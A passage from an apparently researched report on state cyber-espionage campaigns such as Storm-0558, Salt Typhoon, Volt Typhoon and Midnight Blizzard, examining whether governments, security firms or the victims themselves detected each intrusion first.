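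The discovery made the search for other victims much easier. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so any token signed that way came from the hackers. After Microsoft disabled the key, no legitimate system used it, so the hackers' continued attempts to make new tokens with it exposed more of their activity. The hackers also went back to phishing, or tricking people into giving up their logins, which persuaded Microsoft that it had shut them out.

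Microsoft notified individuals later than organisations, starting around 4 July, and gave the FBI a list of affected American accounts on 10 July. The next day, Microsoft published its first post about the intrusion, naming Commerce as a victim without warning the department beforehand. By 25 July the FBI had identified the owners of nearly all the accounts.

Several dates in the Cyber Safety Review Board's account conflict. Most of the differences are small, but one affects how long the hackers had free access, and another affects the order in which Microsoft understood different parts of the attack.

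| Event | Dates given | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | 15 May, or earlier | Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days, so older activity may have left no record |
| State Department's first signal | 15 June; 16 June | Staff saw anomalies on the 15th, and Big Yellow Taxi's alerts followed on the 16th |
| State Department's report to the FBI | Some time from 16 to 26 June; 21 June | The exact date falls within the longer period |
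| First access to Commerce's email | 21 June; 6 June | Microsoft first reported the 21st, and later logs moved the date back |
| Disabling of the stolen key | 24 June, though Microsoft understood the key's role only on the 26th | The Board offers none; Microsoft may have disabled the key as a precaution |

The start date of 15 May deserves the most suspicion because it is 31 days before the State Department's first signal, almost exactly as far back as 30 days of logs would reach. The intrusion may have begun earlier, although the hackers did set up a new server on 15 May, which supports the date.

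### Why so much depended on Microsoft

The evidence about most of the victims was in Microsoft's records, and other investigators had to ask for it. When Commerce requested logs for its own investigation, Microsoft supplied part of what it had and switched on premium logging. Microsoft had never collected the MailItemsAccessed data from before then, because Commerce had not been paying for it. Commerce could therefore learn that hackers had been in its mailboxes, but could not fully check what they had done there.

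British investigators had the same problem. None of the British victims had the premium logs, so the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cyber defence agency, struggled to verify what Microsoft told it. Microsoft's early advice led the NCSC to suspect that the hackers were stealing tokens from phones and other devices. The agency spent two days gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could, but the theory was wrong. Microsoft first reported three affected British accounts and later found more. The NCSC eventually learned the victims' identities through a process the Board calls difficult and time-consuming.

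Microsoft was slow to approach CISA despite their long relationship. The company did not yet know the root cause and was reluctant to share data until it was more certain. CISA made contact first, after re-enacting the email theft in a test account, and Microsoft confirmed that it had watched the re-enactment. Detailed briefings followed.

Some caution was reasonable, as the NCSC's two days of collecting phones show. But the delay kept CISA from working on the problem with the one company that had the evidence. The Board recommended a middle course, in which cloud companies tell the government early what they know and what they don't.

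Legal limits on sharing customers' information were a separate obstacle. Microsoft could not at first tell government departments which of their employees had had their personal email read by the hackers, and suggested that the government obtain a warrant. The rules give customers important protection against being reported to the authorities by their supplier, but in this case they delayed help to employees whom the government was trying to protect.

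Congressman Bacon's experience shows how little a warning can convey. About a month before the FBI contacted him, Microsoft emailed him to suggest changing his password. He thought the message looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed the password directly. He had responded sensibly, but a new password doesn't protect against a forged token. He learned from the FBI that hackers had read his email.

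### Nobody detected the theft of the key

The State Department detected the use of the stolen key, but nobody has detected the theft itself, and Microsoft still cannot say how or when it happened.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the attackers got the key, ranging from an insider who copied it when it was created to a quantum computer that could break the underlying mathematics. It assigned teams to the hypotheses, and each team tried to prove how the theft could have happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now notice if it did. Nine months later, the investigation was still open.

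In September 2023 Microsoft had published an apparent explanation of how Storm-0558 got the signing key. It wrote that a signing system crashed in April 2021 and that an automatic snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, accidentally included the key. Staff moved the dump to a less protected network to study the fault, and Storm-0558 later reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs showing the theft, because it had not kept them long enough, but called this the most probable route.

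Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November 2023 but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. It had considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, since customers who thought Microsoft had found the flaw would assume it had also fixed it.

Storm-0558 did compromise the engineer's account. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the hackers had got into the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its own network, and the hackers used them between April and August 2021 to look for documents about identity systems. This is the only other Storm-0558 intrusion into Microsoft that the company knows of, so it is the obvious candidate for how the hackers got the key, but Microsoft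 has no direct evidence connecting the two.

No later finding has settled the matter. Thompson said at the 2024 hearing that the route was still unknown, and Smith accepted responsibility for all of the Board's findings. As of June 2026, the latest update to Microsoft's online post was the March 2024 correction.

If the hackers took the key in 2021, they had it for about two years before anyone noticed. They became detectable only when they used it, because each forged token had to go to Microsoft's servers and the owner of each mailbox they opened might be watching. If they had never used the key, or had used it only on accounts without detailed logs, they might still have it. By contrast, a thief could use stolen model weights without contacting the owner's systems.

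To detect the theft itself, Microsoft would have needed records of who accessed the key. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys, analyse those logs continuously, and keep them for as long as a key is active and at least two years afterwards. Under that rule, Microsoft could have checked its logs back to 2021, although they might not have revealed a copy of the key in a stray crash dump.

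### More logs by default

Microsoft has slowly made better logs available to standard customers since the intrusion. On 19 July 2023, eight days after disclosing the attack, it agreed to give them more of the audit records that investigators use. In October it began extending the default period for keeping standard logs from 90 days to 180. Premium customers still get a year, and can pay to keep logs for up to ten years.

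The additional records arrived more slowly. CISA announced in February 2024 that all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service would receive the expanded logs, regardless of licence. Other standard customers had to wait until about June 2024 for 19 new types of record, and then only in preview, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024).

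The expanded logs would have helped Commerce and the British victims a great deal, because they could have searched their own records once Microsoft warned them. The logs are less likely to help another victim detect an intrusion first, as the State Department did. Microsoft told customers who feed these logs into their security tools to expect up to ten times as much data, and someone still has to decide what activity is normal and write a rule to flag the rest. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), to which the State Department contributed, offers guidance on using the new logs.

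## When have governments known before the victims?

The clearest public case is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telephone and internet companies. In 2024 American officials found, largely by copying servers the hackers had rented, that the hackers were inside the networks of carriers that hadn't noticed them. Some large carriers first heard of the campaign from a newspaper.

Governments have learned of intrusions before the victims by spying on the hackers directly, as Dutch intelligence reportedly did in Moscow. In 2023 the FBI phoned a small electricity company in Massachusetts to say that Chinese hackers were in its network. Most of the companies in the Salt Typhoon case also learned about their intruders from somebody else. In the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 cases, however, a victim first noticed something odd in its own systems, and the government's intelligence came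 later.

### What Salt Typhoon took

Salt Typhoon is a name for hackers working for China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. Laura Galante, who led the intelligence agencies' side of the American response, described them as contractors in testimony printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Global Networks at Risk* (2025). They broke into at least nine American carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) puts the total at about 80 companies, including foreign ones.

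The hackers accessed the communications of about 150 selected people, including associates of Donald Trump. The FBI (2025) confirmed that they also stole call records and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. American carriers must build their networks so that the police can listen in with a court's permission, and the hackers reached the systems used for this. They obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring, according to a New York Times article summarised in TipRanks' *U.S. launches probe into Salt Typhoon hack after Microsoft alert, NYT reports*. Beijing could have used such a list to work out which of its agents the FBI had noticed.

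The Salt Typhoon campaign had probably run for one to two years before anyone discovered it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Salt Typhoon breach was first detected on federal networks, CISA head says* (2025).

### A group with another name

In January 2025, during her last week as CISA director, Jen Easterly said the agency's threat hunters had found the Salt Typhoon hackers on federal networks before anyone found them at the telecom carriers. The hunters didn't recognize the group at the time. "We saw it as a separate campaign, called another goofy cyber name," she said, according to CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*. The hunters made progress by connecting what they had seen at two civilian agencies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Easterly declined to say when or how they had found the hackers.

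Investigators usually name a hacking group before they know who its members are. At first the name refers only to evidence such as servers, tools and habits, so two teams can unknowingly give the same people different names. A CISA (2025) alert listed OPERATOR PANDA and RedMike among the industry names for activity that overlaps with Salt Typhoon's. CISA could therefore have had good evidence about this group for some time without knowing that it was also inside telephone companies' networks.

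Hunting on government networks gives investigators a close view of one victim. They can examine the agency's machines, see which accounts the intruders used and collect the internet addresses the intruders connected from. They can identify the group's other victims only if those addresses lead to them. The investigators in this case were working for the networks' owner, so the first signal came from a victim.

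The method only works against hackers who attack the government as well as private companies. It also needs staff, and about 1,000 workers had left CISA by September 2026, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). That figure covers the whole agency and doesn't show how many threat hunters left.

### What the rented servers revealed

Hackers often rent virtual private servers, which are shares of a computer in a commercial data centre, and connect to their victims from there. In *Strengthening America’s Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats*, a post on CISA's website, Easterly wrote that her hunters' findings, together with "industry tippers", enabled law enforcement to get images (complete disk copies) of servers that the hackers had leased. Officials could see from these copies how broad the campaign was, and began notifying "known or suspected"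 victims.

CyberScoop describes court orders that allowed the government to seize the servers, whereas Easterly's post mentions only access to images of them. The difference can matter because hackers will notice if a server disappears, but a hosting company can often copy a running server's disk, so investigators can keep watching.

A server the hackers rented may hold records of connections, hacking tools and sometimes stolen files being sent back to them. It can expose dozens of victims at once, including those without useful logs, which many of the breached telecoms systems lacked. But a connection record shows an internet address rather than a name, so investigators have to find out who uses the address and whether the hackers got in there or only tried to. Even then, they may have to visit the victim to learn what the hackers did inside.

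The number of warnings reflects this uncertainty. By December 2024 officials had told several hundred organisations that they might be at risk, when the count of breached telecoms companies was about 80. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) reports that by August 2025 officials had notified at least 600 organisations and found targets in some 80 countries. Presumably the hackers never got into some of the notified organisations.

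Foreign servers are harder for the FBI to reach. A senior FBI official said the hackers had used overseas servers to get into some of the carriers. An American court generally can't compel a foreign hosting company to hand over a disk, so the FBI would need an ally's help.

Hackers can also limit the evidence they leave on each machine. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, describes a system called "Silent Train", which another Chinese group used to get into hundreds of infrastructure networks. It consisted of hijacked devices that the hackers swapped rapidly, so each device would probably hold traces of only a short period of their activity.

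A seizure may come very late. In August 2026, authorities announced that they had seized a full suite of hacking tools from Chinese government-funded attackers. The attackers had used the tools undetected for more than eight years, and their victims included several federal agencies, according to Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*.

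### Microsoft's part

Microsoft may have been the first to detect Salt Typhoon in the carriers' networks. The New York Times reported in November 2024 that the company's researchers had spotted unusual activity earlier that year, which set off a secret investigation in the summer. GeekWire's *Microsoft credited with spotting sophisticated Chinese hack that hit telecoms* relays the newspaper's report that the carriers might still not have known without those researchers. TipRanks adds that Microsoft alerted Verizon and AT&T as well as the government.

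This can be reconciled with Easterly's account, because she always gave some credit to tips from industry, though she didn't name the companies. CISA could have been the first to detect the group anywhere, Microsoft the first to detect it at the carriers, and law enforcement the first to understand how far it had spread. If so, the government did know before the victims, but with a lot of help from a technology supplier.

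If Microsoft had already warned Verizon and AT&T, the carriers surprised by the newspaper's story were probably others. Or the warning may have reached only security staff. A report of odd traffic that named no group might not have sounded much like the campaign that executives later read about.

### Did any carrier notice?

A CISA official insisted that "none of these victims detected this activity" in an interview for CyberScoop's *‘Whatever we did was not enough’*, an investigation based on seven sources. That seems roughly right for the period before the government investigated, but T-Mobile is a partial exception.

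In November 2024, T-Mobile's security chief, Simon, wrote in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (2024) that the company had detected attempts within the past few weeks to get into its systems from another provider's connected network. He said T-Mobile cut the connection and reported what it had found to the government. His team had noticed unauthorised users running commands on the company's network devices, he told Bloomberg News in an interview quoted in Axios' *T-Mobile says it stopped hackers from breaching systems* (2024).

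Simon could not say whether the intruders were Salt Typhoon. The case is also weaker evidence of what a carrier can do unprompted, because by November the whole industry knew to look for Chinese hackers in its routers. Still, T-Mobile detected an intruder through its own monitoring and told the government. A carrier with good logs on its network devices could perhaps have done the same a year earlier.

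### Was it a failure to warn?

The Wall Street Journal first reported the Salt Typhoon hack in September 2024 and named Verizon and AT&T the next month. CRN's *5 Things To Know On The ‘Salt Typhoon’ ISP Hack* confirms this order, though some later accounts wrongly date the first report to October.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Undisclosed | CISA's hunters see the group on federal networks, under another name |
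| By summer 2024 | Microsoft's researchers spot unusual activity |
| Late spring or early summer 2024 | The FBI is investigating |
| September 2024 | The Journal breaks the story; by late in the month, officials are notifying victims every day |
| 25 October 2024 | The FBI and other agencies issue a public statement |
| November 2024 | T-Mobile detects an attempted break-in |
| 3 December 2024 | American and allied agencies publish advice for carriers |
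| January 2025 | Easterly reveals CISA's earlier sighting |

Carriers told CyberScoop that the government had handled them badly. Executives learned about the breach from the press, and then officials from several agencies arrived at once, which one industry source likened to "puppies piling on". Companies lost time repeating themselves by phone while trying to get the hackers out.

Jamil Jaffer, a lawyer who sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board until the Trump administration removed its members, calls the affair a "massive, massive failure" by the government. He thinks CISA's sighting should have prompted a far more aggressive response, perhaps using the court-authorised powers the government had already used to break up a Chinese network of hijacked American routers. He told the House hearing that nobody expects Walmart to put anti-aircraft missiles on its warehouses, so it makes no sense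 to leave telephone companies to face a foreign state alone. David Stehlin, head of the Telecommunications Industry Association, also complained that the government had failed to share information, according to Communications Daily's *U.S. 'Ill-Prepared' to Defend Communications Infrastructure, Lawmakers Told* (2025).

The CISA official was apologetic about the newspaper but defended the agency, saying that the government has to check its facts before it tells a company that spies have broken in, and that some of what the press printed was wrong. The FBI led the notifications, while CISA contacted some companies it already knew and sent out advice on searching for the hackers. The official argued that the campaign might have gone undetected, perhaps to this day, without the agency's hunting.

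Jaffer's best evidence is the gap between early summer, when the FBI was already investigating, and September, when some carriers still did not know they had been breached. How badly this reflects on officials depends on when they obtained the server images, a date that has never been made public. If they had a list of breached carriers in June, they left those companies exposed for about three months. But if the images arrived in September, officials acted quickly, since they were notifying victims every day by the end of that month.

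His claim that the government had the information and "didn't know what to do with it" is less persuasive, at least if he means the first sighting. According to Easterly, the hunters had found a group with a different name at two civilian agencies, and the CISA official said that this activity had nothing to do with telecoms. The government may have been slow to connect its evidence, but that is a different failing from not acting on a warning.

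CISA's argument for checking facts makes sense when warning a single company, since a false alarm wastes the security team's time and makes the next warning easier to ignore. But it doesn't explain why officials couldn't have told the whole industry, in confidence, to search its routers for a Chinese group. One former official said CISA's earlier warnings about the relevant weaknesses were too vague and not aimed at telecoms. There may have been a case for secrecy, because the hackers were listening to some senior people's calls and could have hidden better if word had spread.

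No one can test the claim that the campaign might otherwise still be running, and Microsoft's tip makes it harder to believe, because someone outside government had already noticed the hackers. CISA probably made the discovery faster and much more complete.

Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House adviser on cybersecurity, asked British officials whether their stricter rules for carriers would have prevented the attack. They told her that they would have found it faster and contained it sooner. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and a former American official told CyberScoop that heavily regulated companies get hacked too. But the British claim was fairly modest, and if it is right, better rules would have given the carriers a chance to detect the intrusion before any government did.

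### What the cancelled inquiry left unknown

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated Storm-0558 almost day by day, was also going to examine Salt Typhoon. That inquiry was delayed and had barely begun when the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025. Jaffer says he would have pressed the board to examine what the government knew, when it knew it and what it did about it.

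Because nobody finished that work, the public doesn't know when CISA's hunters first saw the group, or which two agencies it had entered. The public also doesn't know whether Microsoft's tip came before or after CISA made the connection, when the FBI first learned the name of a breached carrier, or how long the FBI then waited to call that carrier. These dates would settle most of the argument between Jaffer and CISA.

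Congress has also struggled to get answers. In December 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley complained that the FBI, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security had not replied to his questions. Verizon had told him it couldn't say more, citing FBI guidance. Grassley (2024) wrote to the attorney general and the FBI's director that he was worried the bureau was interfering with the companies' answers to Congress. The FBI may have had good reasons to protect a live investigation, but as a result neither the government nor Verizon would give a chronology.

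The main findings of 2026 do not address who detected intrusions first. In August, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *Stranger Pings* (2026), the results of an investigation it began in response to Salt Typhoon. The committee found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and connections in the United States long after regulators denied or revoked their licences. One of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). This might help to explain how the hackers' traffic travelled.

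CISA also had a warning before the breaches. A June 2022 report that it had commissioned called the state of American telecoms security "perilous" and found that attackers anywhere in the world could easily compromise the country's networks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the agency kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden, who had fought for its release, believes that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks.

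Wyden may be right that Congress would have acted, but it might have addressed the wrong weakness. One of the report's concerns was SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to route calls and messages between them. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but didn't get into American networks that way, and a second former official agreed that they didn't get in through SS7. More importantly, the report shows that the government knew the networks were vulnerable in 2022, but the government isn't known to have had evidence of a break-in at any carrier until two years later.

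### Dutch spies in Moscow

A government can learn of an intrusion by breaking into the hackers' network instead of watching the victim's. The best-known example comes from the Netherlands. In January 2018 the newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur, citing anonymous Dutch and American sources, reported that hackers working for Dutch intelligence had got into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear in the summer of 2014. Cozy Bear, also known as APT29, was later behind the SolarWinds intrusion. It worked from a university building near Red Square. The Dutch also got control of a security camera in the corridor, so they could photograph people going in and compare their faces with those of known Russian spies.

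In November 2014 the Dutch saw the group attacking the US State Department and told the Americans, who spent about a day fighting the intruders for control of the department's unclassified network. Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, later compared the fight to hand-to-hand combat. He said this before the Dutch story came out, so his account gives that story some independent support, although the Dutch government didn't confirm it.

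Collecting intelligence directly from the attackers, as the Dutch did, can give a government a very large lead. It can learn who the hackers are, whom they plan to attack and sometimes what they have stolen, without any logs from the victim. The NSA's legal limits at home don't prevent this kind of collection, because the hackers' offices are abroad. The Dutch could attribute an intrusion before it was fully under way, whereas attribution usually comes afterwards.

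A government watching from inside an attacker's network may still know little about the victim. It might see commands going to a machine without knowing what the machine does or whether its owner has already noticed. It may also have no good way to tell the owner. The Dutch had to pass their warning to an ally's intelligence agencies, which had to decide what they could repeat without revealing that somebody was inside the Russians' network. This kind of access also ends, and according to de Volkskrant, the Dutch had it for between one and two and a half years.

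### The calls to the Democratic National Committee

De Volkskrant reported that the Dutch also saw Cozy Bear break into the Democratic National Committee, the Democratic Party's governing body, in 2015. American intelligence agencies later said Russian access began in July of that year. In September the FBI called to warn the committee. The published accounts don't establish that the Dutch were the source of that warning, and the FBI had other ways of following the group.

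In December 2016, The New York Times published an account of what happened next. An FBI agent called the DNC's main number, and the switchboard put him through to the help desk. He told a technical contractor, Yared Tamene, that at least one of the committee's computers was infected, and named the hackers as "the Dukes", another name for Cozy Bear. Tamene looked up the name online, searched the system's logs and found nothing. He was not sure the caller was really from the FBI. When the agent called again over the following weeks, Tamene didn't return the calls, partly because he had nothing to report.

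In November the agent told him that a DNC computer was sending information to Russia. The committee's leaders apparently still didn't hear of it. The staff first saw the intrusion themselves in April 2016, after installing better monitoring tools. They brought in the security company CrowdStrike, which found two Russian groups in the network. One, Cozy Bear, had been there since the previous summer. The other, from Russian military intelligence, had arrived in April and stole emails that WikiLeaks published that July.

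The government knew about the intrusion about seven months before the DNC really knew, but its early knowledge achieved little. The FBI was half a mile from the DNC's offices and could have sent someone to see its leaders. The DNC could have asked for a specialist, or at least called the FBI's public number to check that the agent was genuine. It's fair to blame both, but the FBI had most of the information that would have made the call alarming, including the identity of the group, which Tamene didn't know.

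A proper search in the autumn of 2015 might not have stopped the later theft, because a different Russian service carried it out. But it would probably have led the committee to install its monitoring tools earlier, so they would have been running when the second group broke in.

### Volt Typhoon at a small utility

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that gets into power, water, transport and communications networks. American officials believe it wants to be able to disrupt them in a crisis over Taiwan. It mostly avoids malware and uses the tools already on a system, so its activity looks like an administrator's. Easterly credits CISA's hunters with finding it at many infrastructure companies, but Microsoft was also early. It described the group publicly in May 2023 and said it had directly notified targeted or compromised customers.

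Despite that publicity, the public utility that supplies electricity and water in Littleton, Massachusetts, evidently didn't know it had been breached until the FBI called in November 2023. Its general manager, Nick Lawler, told the technology news site The Register that he first suspected the call was a scam. He checked, and federal officials arrived at the utility within days.

The hackers had been in Littleton's network since about February, more than 300 days, according to a case study by Dragos, a security company that worked with the utility. They had entered through a firewall that lacked a security update and taken information about how the utility ran its equipment and how its part of the grid was laid out, which would help someone planning to switch it off.

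The FBI doesn't seem to have explained how it knew. It may have been watching the machines between the hackers and their victims. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the bureau had, with a court's permission, disrupted a network of hundreds of hijacked American routers that Volt Typhoon used to relay its traffic. A router used this way can reveal the addresses at both ends of a connection, much as a rented server can. The FBI would have learned from it that Volt Typhoon was communicating with a device in Littleton, but not what the hackers had taken or whether they had reached the equipment that controls the power.

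Those questions could be answered only with evidence from the utility's own network, which Littleton was poorly placed to collect before the FBI's call. It was a small organisation that relied on an outside firm to manage its firewall. It had been planning to install Dragos's monitoring on its control systems and brought the work forward after the call.

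## When have security companies and technology suppliers been first?

Security companies recognised the attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in January 2021 and warned of mass attacks on its SharePoint document servers in July 2025. In 2025 Mandiant connected a series of break-ins that had gone unnoticed for more than a year on average. Technology suppliers have also caught state hackers, though in two of the best-known cases, at Google in 2009 and Microsoft in 2024, the hackers were in the suppliers' own networks.

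### How a vendor connects cases

A vendor can notice a pattern across its customers that would look like noise to any one of them, because each customer sees only its own network. On 18 July 2025, analysts at the British company Sophos noticed a surge of malicious commands on SharePoint servers in several customers' networks, according to Sophos' *SharePoint ‘ToolShell’ vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* (2025).

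After one confirmed break-in, a vendor can also search its other customers' networks for the same traces, such as the name of a planted file or the address of the hackers' server. But this works only if the hackers leave the same traces elsewhere, which the SolarWinds hackers took care to avoid.

### Exchange, January 2021

Volexity, the small company that had fought the SolarWinds hackers at a think tank, noticed in January 2021 that two customers' Exchange servers were sending large amounts of data to unfamiliar internet addresses that didn't seem to belong to real users. Dark Reading's *More Details Emerge on the Microsoft Exchange Server Attacks* reports that the analysts then found someone sending data to the image and font files for Outlook's web page, which browsers normally only download. The analysts suspected a backdoor, but the hackers were using a flaw in Exchange that the public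 didn't know about.

Volexity's *Operation Exchange Marauder*, published on 2 March 2021, first dated the earliest attacks to 6 January. A few days later, the company revised the date to 3 January. Volexity noticed the traffic that same month, so it detected the hackers within four weeks, which is very fast for espionage. Microsoft attributed the attacks to a Chinese state group it calls Hafnium.

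Other security companies had seen parts of the same campaign. Mandiant had seen hackers abuse Exchange in at least one client's network from January (Bromiley, DiGiamo and colleagues, 2021, *Detection and Response to Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft thanked Volexity and another security company, Dubex, for reporting different parts of the attack.

A research team called DEVCORE had been working on Exchange since October 2020, according to DomainTools. One of its researchers, Orange Tsai, reported the flaws to Microsoft on 5 January, two days after the attacks began. ESET's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* offers two explanations for the timing: either two teams discovered the flaws independently, or the hackers somehow obtained the information. DEVCORE was looking for weaknesses in the software, so its report showed that a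 break-in was possible but not that one was happening, whereas Volexity had evidence from real victims.

Microsoft released an emergency patch on 2 March, eight weeks after DEVCORE's report. Customers ran these servers on their own premises, where Microsoft could see much less than it can in its own cloud.

### SharePoint, July 2025

On the evening of 18 July 2025, the Dutch company Eye Security received an alert from CrowdStrike's monitoring software on one customer's SharePoint server. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) reports that the company's analysts first assumed the intruder had guessed or stolen a password. But the intruder had never logged in. The server's records showed no username for the malicious request, which appeared to come from the page people see after signing out. The analysts then learned that three days earlier another company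 had demonstrated a way into SharePoint that required no password.

Eye Security searched its other customers' networks and found no more active break-ins. With only one victim, it couldn't tell whether this was an isolated attack, so it looked beyond its customers. The hackers had planted a web page that revealed the server's secret keys to anyone who requested it. Eye Security could request the same page from any SharePoint server on the internet, and a reply in the right format meant that hackers had been there. It scanned more than 23,000 servers and found dozens of compromised ones within hours, and eventually more than 400.

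The scan let Eye Security see more of the attack than its customers could, but only because the hackers had put the same page in the same place on every server. It would have missed hackers who worked more carefully.

The company told victims directly where it could, and contacted several governments' cyber response teams. DIVD, a Dutch volunteer group, also helped. Its *Sharepoint Mass-Exploitation (ToolShell) through CVE-2025-53770* (2025) shows that the group started its own search for planted pages on 19 July and began working with Eye Security the next day.

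Speed mattered because the hackers could use the stolen keys to return even after a victim patched the server, unless the victim also replaced the keys.

Eye Security recognised the mass attack probably within about a day of its start, but it hadn't found the first intrusion. *What to know about ToolShell, the SharePoint threat under mass exploitation* reports that Microsoft later found evidence that hackers had been using the flaws since at least 7 July. Some early victims could therefore have had intruders for eleven days before the alarm. The wider campaign's victims reportedly included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons.

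Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to Chinese state groups, but other attackers also used the flaws, so the 400 servers shouldn't all count as state intrusions.

### BRICKSTORM, 2025

The hackers behind BRICKSTORM were much harder to follow from one victim to another. Mandiant began responding to their intrusions in March 2025, at law firms, software companies and business service providers in the United States. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, September 2025) attributes the intrusions to the group UNC5221 and related hackers, all with suspected links to China. The hackers went undetected for an average of 393 days, so a break-in of average length discovered in March 2025 would have begun in about February 2024.

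Mandiant found no malware sample or server name that the hackers had used at more than one victim, so a list of known bad addresses was nearly useless to the next victim. Mandiant looked for repeated behaviour instead.

A firewall rarely needs to log in to an employee's computer, and a network appliance should rarely contact the internet except to fetch updates or report crashes. The hackers copied virtual machines that held passwords, then deleted the copies. In one log that Mandiant published, the whole sequence took 28 minutes in the middle of the night.

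Mandiant also published patterns for recognising the BRICKSTORM backdoor's code, and several customers found the backdoor by searching their backups for these patterns. In some cases it remained only in the backups, because the hackers had already removed it from the live systems. Mandiant had recognised the campaign, but these customers used its patterns to find the intrusions into their own systems.

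The hackers were also watching, and after one victim began investigating, they installed a new copy of the backdoor that was set to stay dormant for months. A victim that stopped looking after cleaning its network would have missed it.

Mandiant's claim to be first is weaker here than Volexity's in the Exchange case. Mandiant was responding to incidents, so in at least some cases somebody had presumably noticed something before it arrived. Its clearest contribution was recognising that the incidents were connected. The published account doesn't give a date on which Mandiant told any government.

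### Google and Operation Aurora

Google was both a victim and a supplier when it uncovered Operation Aurora, a Chinese campaign against large companies. It detected the attack on its own network in mid-December 2009. By the time it published *A new approach to China* on 12 January 2010, it had identified at least twenty other targets and was notifying them.

The New York Times' *After Google’s Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010) reports that Google's engineers gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source of the attacks. On it they saw evidence of attacks on at least 33 other companies, including Adobe, Northrop Grumman and Juniper Networks. American officials used the same method against Salt Typhoon fifteen years later, but Google was a private company and apparently acted without a court order. NDTV's *The unproved charge in Google's China stance* (2010),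 a syndicated version of the same story, adds that Google then alerted American intelligence and law enforcement.

Krebs on Security's *Hack against Google prompts search giant to stop censoring Chinese search results* (2010) notes that Adobe said it became aware of its break-in on 2 January 2010. That was more than two weeks after Google's discovery. Google may have told Adobe, but the dates alone can't prove that.

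It is also unclear what first alerted Google. The Washington Times (2010) reported that a Chinese human rights activist in New York had told the company that someone else was using his email account, and that the other user was traced to Taiwan. If so, a customer deserves some of the credit. The Times reported instead that Google's engineers became suspicious, and Google did not mention a trigger in its post. Both accounts could be true, since the complaint may have made the engineers suspicious.

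While investigating the break-in at Google, the company also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the email of dozens of other activists. This was unrelated to the break-in, and the outsiders had probably tricked the activists into revealing their passwords. Google could have noticed this earlier from its records, but it seems to have looked closely only once it had a reason.

### Microsoft and Midnight Blizzard

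On 12 January 2024 Microsoft detected the group behind the SolarWinds hack, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, in its corporate email. Microsoft (2024) dated the break-in to late November 2023, so the hackers had access for about seven weeks before they were detected.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the attackers tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid being locked out, and through internet connections that ordinary households also used. One password opened an old test account that didn't require a second login check. They then took over a test application with wide privileges, and eventually gave their own applications permission to read employees' mailboxes.

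Microsoft caught the hackers by reviewing records of how programs had accessed its mailboxes and using what it already knew about the group's habits. The previous summer, it had failed to notice that a key stolen from it was being used. It probably helped that this time Microsoft was looking at its own mailboxes and knew the hackers well. The company then used what it had learned to identify other targets and began notifying them.

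The hackers had first searched for emails about themselves, presumably to find out what Microsoft knew. A company investigating state hackers may therefore have to worry that the hackers are reading its investigation.

Microsoft detected the intrusion first but didn't know its full extent at first. On 19 January it said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached its source code. In March it admitted that they had used stolen information to get into some source code repositories, and that it was still trying to evict them (Bajak, 2024, *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained*).

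### Who warned Hewlett Packard Enterprise?

Midnight Blizzard also broke into Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American technology company. HPE learned of the intrusion from an outside party that it has never publicly named.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) received two warnings, according to its regulatory filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). The first came in June 2023 and concerned files copied from SharePoint as early as May. HPE investigated with outside experts and took steps to remove the hackers. The second came on 12 December, when somebody told HPE that a group believed to be Midnight Blizzard was in its email. The hackers had been copying messages since May, so HPE's first clean-up had either missed that access or failed to end it.

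In *HP Enterprise admits suspected state-backed Russian hackers broke into its email system*, Bajak (2024) reports that HPE's spokesman declined to say who had provided the warning. More than a year later, *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Company* (Thomson, 2025), a letter from HPE's lawyer to Maryland's attorney general, still said only that the company "was notified".

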